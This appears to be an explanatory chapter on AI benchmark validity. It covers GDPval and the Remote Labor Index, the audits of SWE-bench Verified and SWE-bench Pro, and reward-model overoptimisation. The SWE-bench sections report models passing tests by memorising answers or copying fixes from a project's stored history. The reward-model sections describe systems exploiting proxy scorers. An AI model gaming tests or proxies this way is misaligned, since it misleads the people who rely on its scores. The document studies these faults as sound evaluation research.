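Dividing an occupation into bounded tasks makes it easier to test, but a score on the tasks may not represent ability in the job. The concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to people who build computer systems. A construct is a quality that can't be observed directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as changes in pupils' test scores, and the inference always rests on assumptions.

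Jacobs and Wallach argue that many systems do harm because their builders forget that a measure differs from the construct it is meant to capture. They cite Human Rights Watch's account of how Universal Credit, a British benefit, calculated a claimant's income over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Both payments were recorded correctly, but the calculation wrongly treated the payments received in a month as that month's earnings.

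They divide construct validity into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a paper on bias in search rankings, also lists. Applied to GDPval, they lead to quite different verdicts:

- Face validity is whether the measure looks plausible. Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation.
- Content validity is whether it covers all relevant parts of the construct. The public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, and none requires talking to a colleague.
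- Convergent validity is whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as the freelance projects described below.
- Discriminant validity is whether it also picks up something else. Instructions to check the work, and especially its formatting, raised GPT-5's win rate by five points, so the score partly reflects presentation. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much presentation matters in the job.
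- Predictive validity is whether it predicts relevant results elsewhere, such as whether a firm that adopts the model finishes its reports sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues did not test this.
- Hypothesis validity is whether it behaves as theory leads one to expect. Longer tasks ought to be harder, and the models' win rates did fall as tasks grew longer.
- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure, including those that Goodhart and Campbell described.

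Few benchmark makers go through such a list. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) collected 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts read these, excluded those that did not introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a standard set of questions about the other 445.

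About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81 per cent relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, and 13 per cent used human ratings. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity.

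Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how an unexamined choice can mislead. Pupils take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model that does well on these questions may fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

The review counts what papers report, so a benchmark could still be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Even so, the low figure for statistical tests is hard to excuse, because researchers can calculate a margin of error without agreeing on what "reasoning" means.

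### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, tests AI on paid computer work, but in February 2026 the top scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Index. If GDPval measures how well AI does such work, the two tests should give broadly similar results.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index*, a test made up of 240 projects, at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had already done the work for clients. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and audio editing. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200.

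Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. A project passes if a majority say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

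In the first results, the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5 passed 1.7 per cent. A non-expert could have spotted many of the failures. Over a third of the deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and 18 per cent had corrupted files.

The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders did. But judges nearly always agree when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted one deliverable in 40 at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on the few deliverables good enough to be in doubt. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

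### Why the two tests disagree

Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and its results are usually text or Office files. The Index consists mainly of visual and audio work, which current models are weaker at. It has this mix partly because evaluators had to be able to judge each project in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left out back-end programming, for example, although AI agents are relatively good at software.

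In later results from the Center for AI Safety, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, which is evidence against the equally obvious explanation of project length. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

The scoring rules also widen the gap between the results. GDPval averages individual verdicts, whereas the Index takes the majority of three. If one evaluator in five would accept a piece of work, it scores 20 per cent on average under GDPval's rule but wins a majority of three only about 10 per cent of the time. The early set-up also lowered scores. Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour per project and little relevant software.

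Scores have since risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 but puts the top score at 16.1 per cent. The two top scores may differ only because they cover different sets of projects, since 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8 per cent and 37 of the 230 that the researchers keep private is 16.1 per cent.

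The improvement comes from the agents' set-up as well as from better models. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Even with these advantages, the best agent fails five projects in six, so the gap with GDPval is narrower but still large.

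The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its evaluators with an LLM judge. It adjusted the judge until it passed about 3 per cent of earlier models' work, as people had. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track relative progress. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge's absolute scores were wrong. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, malformed model, and only a judge who opened the 3D file would have noticed the problem. A judge's agreement with people on weak work is therefore poor evidence that it will agree with them on better-looking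 work. The same caution applies to GDPval's automated grader, which OpenAI calibrated against models from 2025.

### Does AI improve fastest where results are easy to check?

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, offers a general explanation for such uneven progress. It starts from tasks that take much longer to do than to check, such as a sudoku. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Easy verification matters because reinforcement learning needs many accurate scores. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

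Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. There is an objective standard for a good answer, each check takes seconds, and a computer can check many answers at once. The result of a check also closely tracks the answer's true quality, and it ranks answers by how good they are instead of only passing or failing them. People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program.

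OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor fit the claim. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 83 to 97.6 per cent. On ExploitBench, where an attack on software either works or does not, it rose from 78.5 to 100. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, it rose only from 47.4 to 50. But the tests differ in difficulty as well as verifiability, so the scores cannot establish which caused the uneven gains.

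Judged by grading time, the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are easier to check than GDPval's tasks, yet AI does much worse on them. Evaluators needed 11 minutes on average to judge a project that had taken a professional 29 hours, whereas GDPval's graders took well over an hour for a seven-hour task. Checking is quick partly because anyone can reject an obvious failure, such as an eight-second video, at once, and evaluators will need longer as the work improves. Part of the reason AI still does badly is that 11 minutes of a person's time is far too slow for training.

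If Wei is right, developers who steer AI development by scores will improve the measurable part of a job and neglect the rest, much as Holmström and Milgrom's worker neglects whatever earns no bonus. A model might learn to write an excellent quotation without learning to notice that the customer has asked for the wrong product. Similarly, code can pass every automated test yet be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. Employers may mistake a high score for the ability to do the whole job. Brand and Burnham expect that, even if models reached the top of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people in these professions would keep their jobs but spend more time delegating work and checking it.

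The measurable part of a job is not fixed. GDPval's graders assess style and relevance, which exact matching could not capture, and experts can make such judgements on a large scale. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. Rubrics also help, by dividing a broad judgement into narrow ones. In APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, a language model checks each answer against a list of separate facts. The test also mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects, which restores some of the disorder that GDPval leaves out.

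Artificial Analysis goes further with AA-Briefcase, which sets projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of source files. It scores the work against a rubric and rates analysis and presentation separately. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on the rubric and on analysis but did worse on presentation, which a single score would have hidden.

These methods do more to expand what people can evaluate than what they can use for training. OpenAI estimates that an expert's review costs $86 on average, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000, and training requires far more reviews. Developers who want that much expert judgement have to build a model that imitates it, which adds another proxy.

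## SWE-bench Verified: how a shared coding test stopped measuring progress

GDPval's experts needed over an hour to compare two pieces of work, but a computer can check code by running tests. This made programming an attractive subject for a benchmark, and from 2024 AI developers used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped create, to show how well their models could repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same, because many of the tests were wrong and models had seen some of the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after finding similar errors there.

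### What one task contains

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone who finds a fault in open-source software can describe it there in an "issue". A programmer then proposes a repair, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. Careful programmers include new tests with the repair, short programs that check whether the software now behaves as it should.

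Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests with and without each fix, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

An AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the repair, on average 438,000 lines of code. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the repair, so they check that the system has not broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

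In one sound task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test gives the function that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix will pass, however the programmer wrote it.

### From 2 per cent to the standard measure

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. By August 2024 the best systems solved 20 per cent. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but suspected that many tasks were impossible. In one task, the hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see.

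OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them saw a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3 per cent of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or the issue was too vague. OpenAI and the original researchers published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original set to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

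The test soon became a standard part of model launches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), for example, has a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores directly below its opening paragraph, with the new model in first place.

Even then, a score depended on more than the model. A model works on a task through a scaffold, software that lets it search files and run commands. On an easier subset of the original tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the scaffold. Developers also left out tasks that would not run on their computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Epoch AI expects such omissions to make little difference.

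### The audit of February 2026

The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks.

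In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original repair that a valid solution need not share. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. In one SymPy task, the tests cover three faults that the original programmer fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

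The 82 flawed tasks (59.4 per cent of 138) make up 16.4 per cent of all 500. Even a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent if it had never seen the answers and could solve none of them. The best score of the time, 80.9 per cent, was 2.7 points below that ceiling. By the formula used for GOV.UK Chat, the margin of error for that score on 500 tasks is about 3.4 points. The test was therefore saturated and could hardly distinguish the best AI system from a perfect one, although nearly a fifth of the tasks apparently remained unsolved.

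The flaws had mattered much less in 2024. GPT-4o failed 334 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones made up at most a quarter of its failures. A system that scores 80.9 per cent fails about 95 tasks, and if those include all 82 flawed ones, flawed tasks account for 86 per cent of its failures. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of the failures. A developer who works on the remaining failures is mostly trying to satisfy faulty tests.

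The ceiling is approximate because some of the flawed tasks may still be solvable. OpenAI's reviewers considered them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a programmer might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI also did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 usually solved them, their tests probably do not reject many correct solutions, but they could be accepting incorrect ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contained errors, which now looks too low.

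### Models that had seen the answers

The ceiling of 83.6 per cent applies only to a system that has not seen the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required adding an option called `edit_only` to Django, a tool for building websites, although the issue did not clearly ask for it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such an option around version 4.1.

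Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The system's published score of 80.9 per cent could reflect different results on the 418 sound tasks, depending on how many of the 82 flawed tasks it solved from memory. It would have solved about 89 per cent of the sound tasks if it had solved 31 of the flawed ones, and about 97 per cent if it had solved none.

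To look for contamination in other companies' models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied, while another model judged how much the responses revealed. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

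This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but not how many points this added. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in discrediting a test on which a competitor had recently led. But it published examples that others can check, and its evidence also counts against its own model.

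This could happen without cheating, because developers train models on large amounts of public code, including these 12 projects and their repairs. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had compared scores on repairs from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. As a defence, they had proposed to keep adding issues that arose after a model's training. A fixed set of 500 public tasks lacks that defence, so each new generation of models has more opportunity to learn the answers.

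### What maintainers thought of code that passed

OpenAI's audit was mainly about tests that reject good code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of the opposite error, where code passes the tests but project maintainers would not accept it.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human repairs. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. They decided whether to merge each change as they normally would, except that they could not run the usual automatic checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. In the main analysis, METR counted any change that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

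The share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the AI's change was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share on which the change passed the tests. But maintainers also accepted only 68 per cent of the human repairs, all of which their projects had already merged, so they are inconsistent or their standards have changed. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 per cent of tasks and maintainers would merge its work on 25 per cent, the uncorrected gap is 35 points. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives about 37, which reduces the gap to 23. Across the five models, the corrected gap averaged 24.2 points, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

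The correction depends on only 47 human repairs, so the 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR did not include this uncertainty in its published margins. In the example, the corrected gap could be from about 14 to 29 points, which is still substantial. The correction also assumes that maintainers were equally strict about human and AI work, but they may have recognised some of the old repairs, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI models.

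Many changes were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke something else or did not solve the problem. The tests had missed these functional mistakes, so the gap is only partly a matter of taste.

METR's main caveat is that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer criticises it. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. It also tested only models released up to late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks AI is improving fast enough to close such gaps soon. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference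 shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR considered only the leading model at each date.

The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks models often failed were flawed. But METR's sample was small, not random, and drawn from three projects. The standards also differed, because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a test would reject working code, while a maintainer may reject working code that is badly written.

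### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had presented a replacement, designed at Scale AI, that addressed several of these problems. The new test has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the original repairs average 107 lines across four files. For each task, people rewrote the description, listed the requirements and, where necessary, gave the names that the tests expect. This should have prevented failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

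To limit contamination, the researchers divided the tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, which the researchers hoped would deter companies from training on them. Another 276 come from private code bought from start-ups. The researchers kept the last 858 secret as a held-out set, similar to the public tasks but drawn from different projects. If scores rose on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones, the gains would be suspect, as they were when pupils improved on a state's test but not on a second one.

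OpenAI recommended the public set in February 2026, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. About a third of that rise could be due to how the researchers ran the test rather than to better models. The starting figure was GPT-5's score in the first version of the benchmark paper, and a later version gives GPT-5 41.8 per cent on the public tasks.

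OpenAI audited this test too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Some tests again required details that the task did not mention, and some descriptions were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space where the hidden test required two. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

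Systems can pass broken tasks, as the score of 80.3 per cent shows. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, but that score means solving about 587, so at least 105 of the solved tasks must have been broken. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but they were the fault the engineers chose most often for only about 69 tasks. In at least 36 others, either the system guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required, or the flaw did not prevent success. Because broken tasks can be passed, the ceiling of 83.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is not a strict limit.

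Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had found the original fix in the project's stored history and copied it. When it replaced the test with DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. The models had not changed, so one flawed test had been enough to change their ranking.

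### Four faults and their remedies

These findings involve four faults. The first three affect how well a score measures the ability to pass fair tests. The fourth concerns construct validity, because passing tests is only part of what employers mean by good programming.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tests | Too low if they reject good code, too high if they accept bad code | Have experts check every task and read the failures |
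| Contamination | Too high, because memory counts as skill | Use new or private tasks, and compare with a held-out test |
| Saturation | Nearly the same for good and better systems | Set harder tasks |
| Narrow definition of success | Too high as a guide to usable code | Also grade what maintainers care about |

Fixing one fault in a test does not fix the others and may make them worse. SWE-bench Pro had harder tasks and better protection against contamination, but longer tasks give test writers more details to get wrong. Outsiders cannot easily check private tasks for errors; OpenAI could find the mistakes in both tests because it had access to the tasks. Harder tasks also take longer to write. The best agents solve fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), but it has only 20, so each one changes an agent's score by five percentage points. Grading more of what maintainers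 care about also brings their disagreements into the scores, and these were considerable in METR's study.

Models can also copy the answer from a project's history, a form of gaming that happens during the test rather than in training. New tasks would not prevent this if the answer were still in the files. Epoch AI removes the later history from each project and blocks access to the internet. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes a similar change to SWE-bench Pro, which the model's developers were still using in August.

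Checking is becoming easier because AI agents can now run the tests and compare many attempts. In OpenAI's second audit, the agents and engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74 per cent of cases. However, the agents found fewer lenient tests, which are harder to notice because nothing fails.

### What developers report now

OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro, and developers now report results from several tests. In September 2026, Anthropic used Terminal-Bench 4 to promote the coding ability of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). It reported two other tests for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Their results appear in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and, for FrontierCode 2.0, in IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*.

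| Model | FrontierSWE v2 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 41.1% |

FrontierCode is the more direct response to METR's findings. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and that the test measures whether a maintainer would merge the result. Its grading covers style, the quality of the AI's own tests and whether the change goes beyond what the task required. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential requirement or if the AI looks up the solution online.

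Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3 per cent on FrontierCode when Anthropic launched it in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. FrontierCode's stricter definition of success presumably explains part of the difference, but its tasks are also different, and Cognition chose them to be hard. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it has an interest in which skills the test rewards. It has also revised the test since June, so the rise from 29.3 to 49.1 per cent for Anthropic's best model does not measure five months of progress.

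## Reward models: experiments on optimising a proxy too far

A computer can test whether code works, but not whether a letter of condolence is good. To train AI on tasks like writing such a letter, developers often build a reward model, a language model that reads an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like it. They then train another model to write answers that score well. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and because it can score millions of answers cheaply, developers can optimise against it much harder than a government can against a waiting-time target. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that as the score rose, the quality of the answers at first improved, then levelled off and finally declined.

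### An experiment with a simulated human

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Developers then train the model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. They can use the trained model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, an AI system writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

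Testing whether either method goes too far requires an independent measure of quality at many points during optimisation, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's judgements. These smaller models were the proxies. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

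One of the questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100, it gave its highest score to a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model's scores are evidently a poor guide to the right answer to a riddle. This does not spoil the experiment, because it was meant to show how a proxy departs from the standard it was trained to imitate. But the experiment leaves out any difference between that standard and what people want, which was the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

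### The two curves

The researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the system from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original system gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the optimised one gives it with probability π(*y*), then

KL = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a system that used to choose evenly among eight answers now always gives the same one, it is log 8, or about 2.1. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

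Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and looked for formulas that fitted the gold scores. For best-of-*n* sampling they settled on

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning on

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

*R* is the average gold score in standard deviations, with the original system set at zero. The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both differ between curves because they depend on the proxy and the method.

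Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n* sampling (both numbers are invented). The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) = 2. The gold score there is α²/(4β) = 0.8.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

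For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1, at a height of β*d*. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the peak is 1.09, at *d* = 2.72. The formula cannot be right very close to *d* = 0, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. Systems often please a judge by writing longer answers, but penalising length did not prevent the decline.

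The curves cannot show which method is safer at a given *d*, because reinforcement learning moves a system much further for the same improvement. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly varied with the size of the proxy, so a smaller β means a later and higher peak. In the example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to *d* = 5.3 and raises its height from 1.09 to 1.59.

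More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not. Making the answering system larger had less effect than one might expect. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

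Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score rose roughly in proportion to √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40 per cent. The plain logarithm of *M* fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not yet tested any of this with human preferences.

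### Why half of a gain may be luck

A proxy score can overstate an answer's true value even if no system exploits the proxy. Let *V* be an answer's true value, *X* the reward model's error and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ² and τ². The aim is to find the average true value of answers that score *u*.

Define *b* = σ²/(σ² + τ²). The covariance between *V* − *bU* and *U* is σ² − *b*(σ² + τ²), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so *V* − *bU* still averages zero when the score is known. The average true value of answers scoring *u* is therefore

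E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *bu* = *u*σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If the variances are equal, *b* is one half, and half of the expected gain in the score is real. This also follows from symmetry, since value and error are interchangeable in the sum and so contribute equally on average. If both standard deviations are 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8.

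This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and on its own it never makes the true value fall. Choosing from more answers brings a higher score, and half of the increase is always real. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so their proxies must have had another kind of error. They attribute most of the decline to the extremal form, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

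### Errors that remove the gain altogether

The normal distribution is a lenient assumption because extreme values are rare. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from 5 of each than from a value of 0 and an error of 10. High-scoring answers are therefore nearly always good answers with some luck. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are much more common because the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One huge error is then more likely than a large error and a large value together.

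*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, compares cases by how heavy-tailed value and error are. If both have equally heavy tails, half the gain in score is real on average, but any one winner's score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, strong selection picks the options with the largest errors, and the winner's true value falls back to the average.

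For example, suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except for a fault that one answer in 1,000 triggers, regardless of its quality. The fault adds a huge bonus, and the bonuses vary so widely that the answer with the largest bonus always wins. The table compares the winning answer's true value in this case and in the earlier case of normal error.

| Answers to choose from | Normal error, equal variances | Rare, huge errors |
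|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A developer who compared the two reward models on 100 answers would prefer the one that is useless at 10,000.

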